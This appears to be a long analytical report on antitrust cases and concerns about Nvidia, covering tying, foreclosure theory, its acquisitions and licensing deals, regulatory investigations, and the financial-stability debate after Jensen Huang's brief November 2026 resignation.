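With about two-thirds of AI computing power, Nvidia would probably count as dominant in Europe, but its market share wouldn't prove abuse. Akimitsu repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration can rise because efficient companies win customers, so one has to ask why it rose in each market.

Tying, which means making customers take one product to get another, is one of several kinds of conduct that could count as abuse. Nvidia would be tying if it supplied GPUs only to companies that also bought its network equipment. To prove this, an authority would have to show that buyers who wanted only the GPUs couldn't get them on reasonable terms. Selling both in one rack isn't enough, because many customers want the whole rack.

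A dominant seller can also reward loyalty. In 2009 the European Commission fined Intel €1.06 billion for giving rebates to computer makers that bought nearly all their processors from it. The EU's highest court upheld the annulment of the fine in 2024 because the Commission had not properly shown that the rebates could shut out an equally efficient rival. In a shortage, a chip seller could reward loyal customers with earlier delivery, which would be harder to measure than a rebate.

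Buying a possible rival comes under merger law, which is easier to enforce in one respect. The Clayton Act bars acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition, so the government must show likely future harm but doesn't have to prove a monopoly. Funding other companies can also raise problems if they must avoid rival products in return. LeMagIT's *La menace d’un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* (2026) ("Nvidia said to face the threat of an antitrust suit") reports that Nvidia's financing for neoclouds may expose it to such a case. Dayen accuses Nvidia more broadly of using its power to monopolise the AI industry. To prove that in court, a prosecutor would need evidence about particular contracts and customers, such as the deal that gave Nvidia a near-exclusive right to supply equipment in return for its Ohio guarantees.

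### Why a sole supplier might turn customers away

In *A Primer on Foreclosure* (2007), the French economists Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole argued that a supplier with a monopoly over an input may be unable to collect all the available profit while it serves everyone, because its customers can't trust it to limit its sales. This could explain why a supplier would choose foreclosure, even though every customer it refuses is a lost sale. Rey and Tirole were answering economists associated with the University of Chicago, who had argued that a monopolist can already collect all of that profit by charging a high price for the input.

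Suppose Nvidia is the only source of chips, which cost nothing to make, and two cloud companies rent them out to the same users. Each chip rents for $100 minus $1 for every thousand chips on the market. Total rent is highest with 50,000 chips, which rent for $50 each and bring in $2.5 million. Nvidia would like to sell each cloud company 25,000 chips for $1.25 million.

Once the first company has signed, Nvidia can gain by secretly selling more chips to the second. If the second company takes 37,500 chips, the rent falls to $37.50 and its chips earn $1.41 million, so it will pay Nvidia more than $1.25 million. The first company's chips then earn only $938,000, so it loses $312,000. A sensible buyer would foresee this and refuse to pay $1.25 million. Neither buyer has reason to fear a secret sale if each takes 33,333 chips, which puts the rent at $33.33, but Nvidia then collects only $2.22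 million.

Nvidia can get the full $2.5 million by supplying 50,000 chips to just one of the companies. It then earns about $280,000 more, the other cloud company gets no chips, and users pay 50% more per chip and get a quarter fewer chips.

The argument fails if the supplier can't make many more chips. If factories could produce only 50,000, neither customer would have to worry about Nvidia selling many more, and Nvidia could serve both at full profit. Nvidia was short of chips for much of the period since 2023, so this gave it little reason to turn customers away. The motive would be stronger when supply is plentiful.

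The theory also fails if customers can see each other's contracts, if they don't compete for the same users, or if a customer Nvidia rejects can get good chips elsewhere, since Nvidia would then lose the sale to AMD or Google. Nvidia's support for neoclouds is the opposite of what the theory predicts, because it increased the number of companies competing to rent out its chips.

Foreclosure is a more serious concern in the markets next to AI chips, such as networking, because Nvidia has kept its GPU prices below what the market would bear. If it charged as much as customers would pay, the Chicago argument would apply, and Nvidia would gain nothing by forcing them to buy an overpriced network, because they would pay that much less for the GPU. But in the earlier example of rationing, a chip with a list price of $30,000 was worth $40,000 to a buyer who might otherwise miss out. That buyer would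 still accept if Nvidia also required them to take network equipment that costs $8,000 more than an equally good rival's. Nvidia could then earn $8,000 more per chip without changing the list price, and the cheaper network supplier would lose the sale.

Tying can also protect the GPU business. A customer whose network comes from an independent supplier can add another maker's chips later, and a start-up with a good chip can sell it without also building a network. If independent network suppliers disappear, a new chipmaker has to enter the chip and network markets at once.

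### China's conditions on Mellanox

American and EU authorities cleared Nvidia's 2020 purchase of Mellanox, a network equipment maker, without conditions. China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) approved it that April but forbade Nvidia to require customers in China to buy its GPUs and networking equipment together, or to give worse prices, service or software to those who bought only one of them. Nvidia also had to keep its products compatible with other companies' equipment and continue to supply the Chinese market on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.

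After the American export controls of 2022, Nvidia could no longer fully comply with a broad reading of the Chinese supply condition. SAMR opened an investigation in December 2024, a week after Washington tightened its chip controls again. In September 2025, during trade talks with the United States, SAMR announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated both the 2020 conditions and China's anti-monopoly law. It did not describe the conduct behind the finding, and Nvidia said it complied with the law in all respects.

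That November, the White House said that China had agreed, as part of a trade truce, to end its investigations of American chip companies. SAMR had not announced a fine by then, and the case is not known to have gone beyond the preliminary finding. The timing and the lack of detail suggest that SAMR was using the case at least partly as a bargaining tool, so the finding is weak evidence that Nvidia tied its products.

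### The attempt to buy Arm

In September 2020 Nvidia agreed to buy Arm, a British company, for $40 billion. Arm designs the processors in nearly all smartphones and a growing number of data-centre machines. It makes its money by licensing the designs to companies that compete with one another, including several of Nvidia's rivals.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block Nvidia's purchase of Arm in December 2021. It argued that Nvidia could withhold or delay Arm's designs to weaken rivals in data-centre processors, network chips and driver-assistance systems. Nvidia would also have seen the confidential product plans that licensees share with Arm. British and EU authorities had also opened in-depth investigations.

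There was a strong case that Nvidia would restrict rivals' access to Arm's chip designs if it bought the company. Arm's revenue was about $2 billion a year, so Nvidia could have afforded to lose some licence fees in exchange for more chip sales. Many licensees had also spent years building software around Arm's designs and couldn't easily switch. Nvidia promised to keep licensing the designs openly, but it abandoned the purchase in February 2022, before any court had ruled. SoftBank, Arm's owner, kept a $1.25 billion deposit.

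### Open inquiries in France and the United States

French investigators raided Nvidia's local offices in September 2023 as part of an inquiry into cloud computing. The inquiry later became a separate case about Nvidia. *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence) warned in 2024 about the AI industry's dependence on CUDA. On 9 July 2026, the authority's head of investigations said the Nvidia investigation was almost finished but gave no date for a ruling. Journalists had been predicting charges for two years. In late October, the case was still open and the authority had announced no charges.

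French law caps a fine at 10% of a company's worldwide annual revenue. Nvidia's revenue was about $216 billion for the year to January 2026, so the cap would be close to $22 billion, about a third of its $65.3 billion net income in the October 2026 quarter. An order to change how it sells chips could cost Nvidia more than the fine. The French authority remains interested in the wider subject and co-hosted a meeting of G7 competition authorities in Paris on 4 December, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

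The European Commission has reviewed Nvidia's acquisitions but is not known to have opened a formal case against it for abuse of dominance. In December 2024 it cleared Nvidia's acquisition of Run:ai, whose software helps companies use their GPUs more efficiently. The Commission thought Nvidia was probably dominant in data-centre GPUs, but it found that customers had good alternatives to Run:ai and that Nvidia had little ability or reason to make its chips work badly with competing software.

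The broadest inquiry is by the US Justice Department, which has been investigating Nvidia since Joe Biden's presidency. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, says the inquiry covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and its sales methods, including whether the company pressured buyers.

The most specific allegation appears in 鲍, *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* ("Report: US Justice Department asks about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face"), a Chinese account of the same Reuters report. Officials are asking whether Nvidia offered customers larger chip allocations if they also bought its network equipment and Groq processors. If so, Nvidia would have been using the shortage to tie products, much as in the $8,000 example. The report relies on anonymous sources, and officials often ask about conduct that turns out not to have happened.

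Seyfferth (2026), a German article relaying reporting by the news site Semafor, described the antitrust investigation as still active on 12 November 2026. The investigation was one of three Justice Department cases that could affect Nvidia, and it has produced no charge.

### Groq: a licence instead of a purchase

In December 2025 Nvidia announced a deal with Groq, a start-up that designed chips for running AI models quickly. Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other executives, but did not buy the company. The price was $17 billion according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026), and $20 billion according to Stan.

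American companies must notify the government before most large acquisitions and wait for its review. A non-exclusive licence usually doesn't count as an acquisition under these rules, because the technology's owner can still use it and license it to others. According to Free Press Journal's *US Justice Department Probes Nvidia's Licensing Deal With Groq*, Groq continues to operate independently.

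The Justice Department began looking into the Groq deal soon after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Stanciuc (2026) writes in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that officials want to know whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid a merger review. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters that the deal was "a prime example of the American system working as designed".

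Investors had valued all of Groq at $6.9 billion three months earlier. Nvidia paid at least two and a half times that amount for a licence that Groq can also sell to others. The price makes more sense if Nvidia was mainly paying for the engineers or for the removal of a competitor, although Nvidia may have thought that investors had undervalued the technology. Ross, who had spoken publicly about customers' fear of Nvidia, now works there. Groq still formally exists, but it will find it much harder to compete without the people who designed its chips.

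As of September 2026 the Justice Department had not brought a case, but it could still challenge the deal under the Clayton Act, which also covers deals that companies don't have to report. The penalty for failing to report an acquisition is a much smaller threat. In 2025 it was about $53,000 a day, or $19 million a year, roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia paid.

### Intel: a stake in a competitor

Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy about 4% of Intel for $5 billion, at $23.28 a share. The two companies also agreed to develop processors together, including Intel data-centre CPUs that connect directly to Nvidia's GPUs. The FTC cleared the investment that December, and Nvidia completed it within days. No authority is known to have challenged it since.

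Intel had made its own AI accelerators, so the deal gave Nvidia a stake in a competitor. A 4% holding does little to discourage competition, because if Nvidia won a sale that cost Intel $100 of profit, Nvidia's Intel shares would lose only about $4 of value. The joint products matter more because they give Intel a reason to design its processors around Nvidia's GPUs, which may make it less interested in selling a rival accelerator. The deal could also increase competition in CPUs, where Intel had been losing customers to AMD.

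### Hugging Face: where developers find their models

On 3 September 2026 Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. The site holds more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets, and 18 million developers use it. Nvidia would pay $11.9 billion to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retain staff, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* ("Nvidia's Hugging Face purchase: US Justice Department reviews the effect on AI competition") (方, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

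The Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals. Hugging Face also maintains free software that developers use to run the models, including versions for AMD's, Google's and Amazon's chips. If Nvidia let those versions fall a few weeks behind, new models would work on its own chips first. *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia over $13 billion Hugging Face*, published by Tom's Hardware, adds that Hugging Face sells AI infrastructure, so Nvidia could promote its chips there.

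Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $107.6 billion in the October quarter, or about $430 billion a year at that rate. If owning Hugging Face raised those sales by just 1%, Nvidia would earn about $3.2 billion more in gross profit a year, enough to recover the purchase price in four years.

Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open. EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) reports that Nvidia said Hugging Face will work with other cloud and chip providers. This assurance would be more reassuring if it covered how soon rivals' chips would get support for new models. By 29 October the Justice Department had not challenged the deal and was not publicly known to have made a "second request", the demand for documents that begins an in-depth merger review.

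The department has also reviewed Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which maintains the open-source software that many supercomputers use to schedule jobs. Stan reports that Nvidia was in talks to buy Reflection AI, a developer of open models, or to invest more in it. None of these companies is very large next to Nvidia, but together they would give it influence over how developers find a model, when the model runs and which chip runs it.

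### Nvidia's defence

When reports of the American investigation appeared in 2024, Nvidia gave its standard reply that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever works best for them. Frontier labs are good evidence for this, since Google and probably Anthropic could keep training their models without Nvidia.

But a company can earn a monopoly fairly and then protect it illegally. In 2001 an American appeals court ruled that Microsoft had done this with Windows, partly through contracts that discouraged computer makers from promoting a rival web browser. Likewise, the quality of Nvidia's GPUs doesn't rebut the allegation that it used them to sell network equipment. Nvidia's argument that customers have a choice is also much weaker for a start-up that can't afford to rewrite its software. The public evidence supports Nvidia's claim that it built a better product, but doesn't show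 whether it also attached improper conditions to scarce chips.

### What each remedy would change

| Remedy | What it would change | What it would leave alone |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to supply without discrimination | Nvidia's freedom to favour some buyers | High prices and dependence on CUDA |
| Software interoperability | The cost of switching to other chips | Who gets scarce Nvidia chips |
| Merger limits | Future deals with rivals and software companies | The position Nvidia already has |
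| Separating finance from supply | Nvidia's ability to win sales with its credit | Its advantage in chips and software |
| Public reporting of allocation | How easily outsiders can detect favouritism | Nvidia's right to choose its customers |

A duty to supply on equal terms would address the complaints about allocation most directly, but somebody would have to define those terms. Nvidia could still say that one customer's building was not ready, so a regulator would need engineers who could check. Rey and Tirole also point out that such a rule can help a monopolist. In the example with two cloud companies, equal terms would prevent Nvidia from secretly selling extra chips to the second. Nvidia could then sell 25,000 chips to each for the full $2.5 million, and users would pay the same $50 as if one company had been shut out. This risk matters less in a shortage, when Nvidia has no extra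 chips to sell.

Interoperability would reduce dependence on CUDA. One simple step would be to remove a clause in Nvidia's software licence that forbids users to translate certain CUDA output to run on other companies' chips. Making Nvidia share its libraries would go much further, but it would also give rivals the benefit of work that Nvidia paid for and reduce its incentive to do more such work. In 2004, the European Commission ordered Microsoft to share technical information with rival makers of server software, and Microsoft did not fully comply until 2007.

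Merger limits are easier to enforce because an authority can act before the companies combine. To catch deals like Groq's, governments would have to require notice when a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires its leading staff at the same time. Such a rule would have little effect on Nvidia's existing chip business.

Separating finance from supply has a precedent in 1938, when the Justice Department charged General Motors, Ford and Chrysler with pressuring dealers to use their affiliated finance companies. A jury convicted General Motors the following year. Nvidia does the reverse of what the carmakers did, using its credit to sell chips. A complete ban on Nvidia's guarantees would hurt the neoclouds that can't borrow cheaply without them. Authorities could instead let Nvidia offer guarantees but forbid it to demand that a customer's site use almost only Nvidia equipment.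 Neoclouds could then still borrow more cheaply, and rivals could compete to equip the site.

Public reporting is the mildest remedy and probably the best place to start. Nvidia could publish, after a delay of perhaps six months, how many chips each large customer ordered and when it delivered them. An authority could then check whether deliveries slowed after a customer met one of Nvidia's rivals or declined to buy Nvidia's network equipment. Customers would object that competitors could work out their plans from the figures, so Nvidia might have to give the most sensitive figures to the authority alone.

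### The conflict with export policy

Some of these remedies conflict with American export controls. If CUDA programs ran easily on any chip, AMD would benefit, but so would Huawei, and Chinese developers would have less reason to keep using American technology. A duty to treat all buyers equally would clash with the January 2026 export rule, which puts American orders first.

A single dominant supplier is also useful to the US government. Officials can ask Nvidia for its sales records, as they did in the Megaspeed case, instead of collecting them from a dozen chipmakers. They have less reason to weaken a company that helps them enforce their rules and on whose sales to China the government has collected a 25% duty. When Reuters asked about Hugging Face, the Justice Department declined to comment on the case but added that it would "continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence",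 which is an odd statement from an antitrust enforcer. The reporting gives no sign, however, that President Trump has intervened in the investigation.

The conflict between antitrust enforcement and export controls is smaller than it looks, because most of Nvidia's serious rivals are also American. If AMD, Google and Amazon took half of its sales, Washington would have more companies to supervise, but it could still require a licence for every advanced chip they exported and apply the foreign direct product rule to chips made at TSMC. Akimitsu argues that antitrust can't reach the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain because they are in foreign or state hands. But Nvidia is American, so the US government can apply both antitrust law and export controls to it. Merger limits, a ban on exclusive conditions and confidential reporting of allocation would do little to help China. Export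 policy gives Washington a good reason to be careful about forcing Nvidia to open CUDA, but it hardly justifies letting Nvidia tie network equipment to scarce chips.

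## November 2026: a change of chief executive and the question of systemic importance

Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026, after running the company for 33 years. He returned to the job eleven days later with help from the president of the United States. While he was gone, investors had to guess whether Nvidia would keep financing its customers, and several politicians asked whether the company had become too big to fail.

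### Out and back in eleven days

Huang left after press reports about his personal relationships, including one with an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore neocloud under criminal investigation over chip exports. Citing public reporting, Senator Jack Reed's office called the executive a suspected Chinese intelligence asset in *Reed Statement on NVIDIA CEO Resignation* (2026). The suspicion has not been confirmed.

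*Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia caps a comeback bid that stumbled*, an Associated Press article by Chan and Ortutay (2026), describes the events after Huang's resignation. Colette Kress, the finance chief, immediately became interim chief executive, and the board appointed its first chairman, Harvey Jones. Employees, investors and other supporters, including Elon Musk, signed a petition for Huang's return. On 17 November Huang wrote that he would be "honored" to come back. Later that day Jones told investors that the board had unanimously accepted Huang's resignation and did not intend to reinstate him. On 23 November the board unanimously reinstated him.

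President Trump had lobbied for Huang's return in public and in private. He said on 16 November that he "would certainly not mind" it, and over the following weekend he posted that it would be the best thing for the company and the country. He spoke to Huang that Sunday, and his administration assured Nvidia that it had no national security concerns. He told CNBC the next day that "the board decided to do what we wanted them to do."

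Nvidia's announcement was more restrained. The board said it was satisfied with Huang's candour, and that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had made it confident that his return posed no security risk. In both accounts the government's advice mattered, but neither shows whether the board would have changed its mind without it. The fall in the share price that week gave the directors another reason to do so. There is no public evidence that Trump threatened the company, but a threat was hardly necessary, because Nvidia depends on the government for export licences and the Justice Department had several open cases that could affect it.

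The investigations continued after Huang returned. Trump had said in the week of the resignation that the FBI was investigating, so part of the government was vouching for Huang before the FBI had finished. A committee of Nvidia's independent directors is also still investigating. The board has set up another committee to oversee national security and export controls, and the company is looking for its first chief compliance officer.

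Congress has questioned Huang as well. The Senate Banking Committee asked him and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, to testify, and threatened to subpoena them if they refused (Pringle, 2026, *Senate Banking Committee asks Jensen Huang and Howard Lutnick to testify*). Huang testified behind closed doors to two House committees at the start of December, and a White House official said Lutnick would appear before the Senate committee (CBS News, 2026, *Howard Lutnick to testify about Nvidia before Senate committee*). Huang then answered senators' questions for three and a half hours. The subjects included chips diverted to China and Nvidia's lack of a succession plan (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Faces Senate, Job Security Questions*). Dayen (2026), in *Will Democrats Broaden the Nvidia Probe?*, complains that the House testimony did not focus on Nvidia's business model.

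### What share prices showed

Nvidia's shares opened more than 14% lower on the day Huang resigned, then recovered to a loss of about 7% (Tangermann, *It’s a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia*, 2026). CoreWeave fell 6.4%, and other neoclouds also fell (International Business Times, *CoreWeave Stock Tumbles as Jensen Huang Exit Rattles Nvidia-Backed Neoclouds*, 2026). CoreWeave's loss reversed only part of the sharp gain that its results had produced the day before.

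The next week was far worse for the whole market. Associated Press' *US stocks surge and recover half of last week's plunge* (2026) reports that the rally of 23 November recovered half of the losses, which implies that the S&P 500 index of large American companies had fallen by 8 or 9%. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks surge as Nvidia's Huang reinstatement reignites AI trade* (2026) gives the closing prices for the day Huang returned.

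| Company or index | Relation to Nvidia | Change on 23 November |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | | +31.5% |
| CoreWeave | customer that Nvidia partly owns | +22.3% |
| Micron | supplier of memory | about +19% |
| Intel | partner that Nvidia partly owns | +16.3% |
| Oracle | customer | +12.3% |
| AMD | rival | +6.9% |
| Nasdaq Composite | index with many technology shares | +6.5% |
| S&P 500 | index | +4.7% |

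Nvidia's 31.5% rise on the Monday was its biggest in a day since May 2003, according to The Straits Times' *US stocks rebound as Jensen Huang returns as Nvidia CEO* (2026), and it added nearly $1 trillion to the company's value. A rise of that size cancels out a 24% fall, so investors apparently thought Nvidia was worth about a quarter less without Huang. The true gap may have been wider, because some of them probably expected him back. If investors had seen a one in five chance of his return on the Friday, Monday's rise would reflect only four-fifths of the gap, and the full gap would be about $1.2 trillion.

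That figure is a poor measure of what Huang is worth to Nvidia, because investors also learned from his return that the government did not regard him as a security risk and that the president would intervene on Nvidia's behalf. Kedrosky includes "the creation of the Trump call in markets" among the consequences (a call is an option that pays off when a price rises). He also argues that without Huang, Nvidia's support for its customers and for the value of its chips would have been at risk. One day's share price can't separate the value of Huang's management from the value of his friendship with Trump or his willingness to spend Nvidia's money on customers.

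Some of the rise may also have come from funds that have to buy when a share goes up. These funds promise twice a share's daily return, so they hold $200 of exposure for every $100 of their investors' money. If the share rises 31.5%, the investors' money grows to $163 and the exposure to $263, but the fund needs $326 of exposure and must buy another $63. If the share falls, the fund has to sell.

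The differences between companies' share price gains are a better guide to dependence on Nvidia. If customers could easily replace its chips, good news for Nvidia should have been bad news for AMD. AMD rose anyway, but only about as much as the Nasdaq, while Nvidia's suppliers and the customers it finances gained two or three times as much. This suggests that investors thought the whole AI boom was at stake and that these suppliers and customers had the most to lose.

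But an indebted company's shares swing widely on any news about its industry. Suppose a neocloud owns $100 of assets and owes $75, so its shares are worth $25. If investors decide that the assets are worth $105.60, the shares rise to $30.60, a gain of 22%. CoreWeave's shares could therefore have jumped without a large change in investors' view of its business.

Other news was moving markets too. Oil prices fell sharply on the day of Huang's return, and investors had been worrying about a rise in interest rates. In the week of the plunge, the US government had tightened its rules on data centres that serve Chinese companies, and Nvidia had stopped selling its H200 chips to China. Nvidia's own gain also made up only about a third of the S&P 500's rise, which was worth $2.8 trillion if the companies in the index were worth about $60 trillion.

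### Lenders were worried before and after

Lenders to the neoclouds had become nervous before the resignation. The Chinese financial news service 财联社, in *“AI央行”大地震，冲击会沿融资链传多远？* (2026) ("Earthquake at the 'central bank of AI': how far will the shock travel along the financing chain?"), reports that the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose 94% between 1 October and 5 November, then steadied. A bond issued by the neocloud IREN lost 23% of its value in three days in early November. The first reports about Huang came out in late October, so they may have contributed to the later market moves but not to those in early October.

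Most neocloud shares rose in the week Huang resigned, while Nvidia's fell. The same report interprets this as a sign that investors thought the trouble was mainly Nvidia's own. That is reasonable for the first few days, but it fits less well with CoreWeave's 22% jump when Huang returned.

Huang's return impressed CoreWeave's lenders much less than its shareholders. On 28 November, the economist Jason Furman wrote in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* (2026) that CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded about 15%. CNBC had reported a yield above 16% on 6 November, before the resignation. Huang's return may have helped a little, but lenders still saw a serious risk that CoreWeave would default.

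Furman also reports that insurance against a CoreWeave default cost about 12% of the debt a year. If lenders expected to lose 60% of their money in a default, that premium would correspond to a 20% chance of default each year, because 0.20 × 60% = 12%. The real chance is probably lower, since sellers charge extra for bearing the risk. For Oracle, which is borrowing heavily to build data centres for OpenAI, the premium was about 3%, which corresponds to a roughly 5% chance of default each year on the same assumption.

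None of this shows what would have happened if Nvidia had stopped supporting its customers. Nvidia was bound by the guarantees it had already signed, regardless of who was in charge, so only new support was in doubt. Large loans take weeks or months to arrange, so eleven days was too short a time to see whether neoclouds could borrow without Nvidia's help. A comparison of the terms of similar loans with and without its backing over several months would be better evidence.

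The episode is somewhat better evidence of dependence on Huang himself. Marketplace's *With Jensen Huang out, what's next for Nvidia and Big Tech?* (2026) notes that about 60 people reported directly to him, far more than to most chief executives. That makes him hard to replace. Investors were worried about Nvidia's future decisions, but the company went on selling chips, and Kress presented record results five days after Huang left.

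### Too big to fail?

Federal Reserve officials had been discussing the financial risks of AI since the summer. The Next Web's *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* reports that Jeff Schmid, head of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, raised the question about the whole industry in August. After the resignation, people asked the same question about Nvidia.

Sheila Bair ran the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, during the 2008 crisis. 财联社 reported her as saying that Nvidia is nowhere near too big to fail in the sense that bank regulators use. Nvidia is less exposed than a bank to a sudden loss of confidence, because it would still have products customers wanted, and its high market value gives it a cushion. But she also said that Nvidia's fall would be a considerable earthquake, and that regulators should watch how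 much banks and the rest of the financial system stand to lose.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia, estimated in the same report that Nvidia's financial commitments total about $400 billion. This seems to include up to $125 billion of support for the August partnerships with financial firms, which had closed no loans by mid-November. He thought Nvidia would have to be close to ruin before all the guarantees were in danger, but he would not call the system safe.

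On the day of the resignation, Reed, a Democrat, called for full transparency about how Nvidia finances other companies. He also wanted a study of whether Nvidia is too big to fail and how its troubles could affect banks and credit markets. This is a modest request and doesn't conflict with Bair's view. Even if she is right that Nvidia isn't like a bank, regulators would need the figures to know who would lose money if it failed.

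Senator Adam Schiff, also a Democrat, was more concerned about who would pay for a rescue. In *No AI company is too big to fail*, Schiff (2026) calls for Congress to declare in advance that taxpayers won't rescue AI companies or their investors. Investors who expect a rescue take bigger risks and lend at interest rates that are too low, so they would be more careful if they believed Congress would refuse.

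A refusal to rescue Nvidia is hard to make believable. Schiff recalls that in 2008 both parties reluctantly approved a bailout because the alternative looked worse, and a future Congress could do the same, whatever this one declares. Since 2010, the law has required the Federal Reserve's emergency lending to go through programmes open to many borrowers, so the Fed can't repeat rescues designed to save a single company. Congress could still vote to spend money on one. Schiff's refusal would be more convincing if lenders could clearly survive Nvidia's failure, and he asks regulators to reduce the risks before a crisis.

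Common Dreams' *‘Too Big to Fail’?* (2026) calls Trump's intervention the first government bailout of the AI industry, and reports warnings from Senator Bernie Sanders and the former labour secretary Robert Reich that taxpayers may have to pay for the next one. "Bailout" is the wrong word, since the government spent nothing and took on no debts. But Trump did show that he cared who ran Nvidia, and investors may now expect more help from him than before.

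### How losses could spread

Trouble is most likely to start with the neoclouds. They have no other business to fall back on, and many have borrowed against chips that lose value as newer ones come out. If chip rents fall, a neocloud has less cash to pay its lenders and its chips sell for less. Nvidia's promises would protect some of the lenders, but if Nvidia couldn't keep those promises, the loss would pass to the borrower and then to the banks and funds behind it.

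A letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published in January describes how this could become a wider crisis. If neoclouds failed, investors would expect less revenue from AI generally and would mark down the shares and bonds of stronger companies as well. Short-term lenders to funds holding a lot of AI debt might demand their money back. The funds would have to sell assets quickly, which would push prices down further, and lenders would then cut back on credit to businesses unrelated to AI.

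Much of the money comes from private credit funds, which raise capital from investors and lend it to companies outside the banks and the public bond market. The letter cites a projection that they will provide $800 billion for data centres over two years. Outsiders know little about these loans. State pension plans in New York and Pennsylvania have put money into one such data-centre investor, so losses could reach people who have never bought an AI share.

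Furman thinks a crisis like that of 2008 is unlikely, largely because these lenders have borrowed little themselves. Before 2008, firms that held risky mortgage assets had borrowed so much that their assets were 30 to 40 times their capital, often with loans they had to renew overnight. A firm with assets 30 times its capital is bankrupt if those assets lose 3.3% of their value. The listed funds that make many private credit loans have about a dollar of debt for every dollar of shareholders' money, so they could lose half of their assets before their own lenders lost anything. The terms of their loans and debts are also more closely matched, which makes a sudden run less likely.

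For example, a fund might have $100 of loans, including $20 to AI companies, and owe a bank $50. If all the AI borrowers defaulted and the fund lost 60% of what it had lent them, it would lose $12. Its shareholders would have $38 left instead of $50, and the bank would still be safe. The fund would probably lend less for a while, which would hurt other borrowers, but this is much milder than a bank failure.

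Furman also finds it reassuring that everyone is nervous. Before 2008, investors treated mortgage-backed bonds as completely safe. Today they charge CoreWeave 15%, which at least partly compensates them for the defaults they expect. This argument works well for the neoclouds' unsecured bonds but less well for debt that Nvidia supports, because a lender who relies on Nvidia's credit rating may be less nervous than it should be.

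He concedes that the risk is growing. The five biggest spenders on AI put about half of their operating cash flow into capital spending in 2024, and 95% in the latest four quarters. New borrowing paid for about 9% of that spending in 2024 and about a third in the year to mid-2026. If their operating cash flow fell now, they would have to borrow more or build less.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is more worried about borrowing by investors and the largest technology companies. According to 财联社, a chapter in its October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* warned that rising debt among AI companies and their investors could cause wider problems. The hyperscalers' share of new investment-grade bonds, which rating agencies consider fairly safe, rose from 1% to 10% in two years. Hedge funds and individuals have also borrowed to buy shares, or bought funds with borrowing built in, and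 may be forced to sell when prices fall.

Falling share prices would also make people feel poorer and spend less. Reed points out that millions of Americans own Nvidia shares through retirement accounts and pension funds. Furman expects the effect on spending to be limited, because households did not spend much more when their shares went up.

The most direct threat to the economy is probably a fall in investment. Schiff puts AI investment in 2026 at nearly $1 trillion. If lenders became more cautious, neoclouds and labs would cancel data centres, and builders, electricians and equipment makers would lose work even if every bank stayed solvent. Jason Wu, a lead author of the IMF chapter, worries that the economy and the markets now depend on the same source of growth, so a fall in one could make the other worse.

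Furman and the IMF therefore disagree less than their tone suggests. He argues that the financial system probably wouldn't multiply the losses as it did in 2008, while Wu describes a severe downturn that needn't include a banking crisis. Nvidia could make such a downturn worse by failing to honour its guarantees or refusing to sign new ones. But Nvidia seems unlikely to fail unless demand for AI computing had already collapsed, and that collapse would cause most of the damage. The evidence for systemic importance is stronger for AI investment as a whole than for Nvidia alone.

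### Why US regulators can't treat Nvidia like a bank

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, after the financial crisis, to look for dangers that individual regulators might miss. The Treasury secretary chairs it, and the heads of the main financial regulators have votes. The Council can put a company that isn't a bank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if the company's distress could threaten US financial stability. This is called designation, and it requires a two-thirds majority that includes the Treasury secretary.

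However, the Council can normally designate only a company that is "predominantly engaged in financial activities". That means at least 85% of the revenue or 85% of the assets of the company and its subsidiaries must come from or relate to finance.

Financial revenue is far below 85% of Nvidia's total. The company took in about $177 billion in the six months to July 2026, nearly all of it from selling products. Its gains on shares were $23.7 billion. Even if regulators counted all of those gains as financial revenue, the share would be 23.7 ÷ (177 + 23.7), or about 12%. To reach 85% with the same chip sales, Nvidia would have needed about $1 trillion of financial revenue in those six months.

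The asset test is closer, because Nvidia owns no chip factories and its share portfolio is growing quickly. The portfolio was worth $99 billion in July. It would reach 85% of Nvidia's assets only if everything else the company owned was worth $17.5 billion or less, but customers' unpaid bills alone came to $63.1 billion. Regulators might treat some bills with long payment terms as loans. Even if they counted every unpaid bill toward the 85%, Nvidia's non-financial assets would have to be worth less than about $29 billion, not counting any cash. Nvidia spends about that much on making its products in a single quarter, so its unsold stock, equipment and purchased technology very probably exceed the limit.

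Neither test measures the guarantees properly, because a guarantee may bring in very little revenue and is a possible debt rather than an asset. Nvidia could therefore double its guarantees without getting any closer to the 85% threshold.

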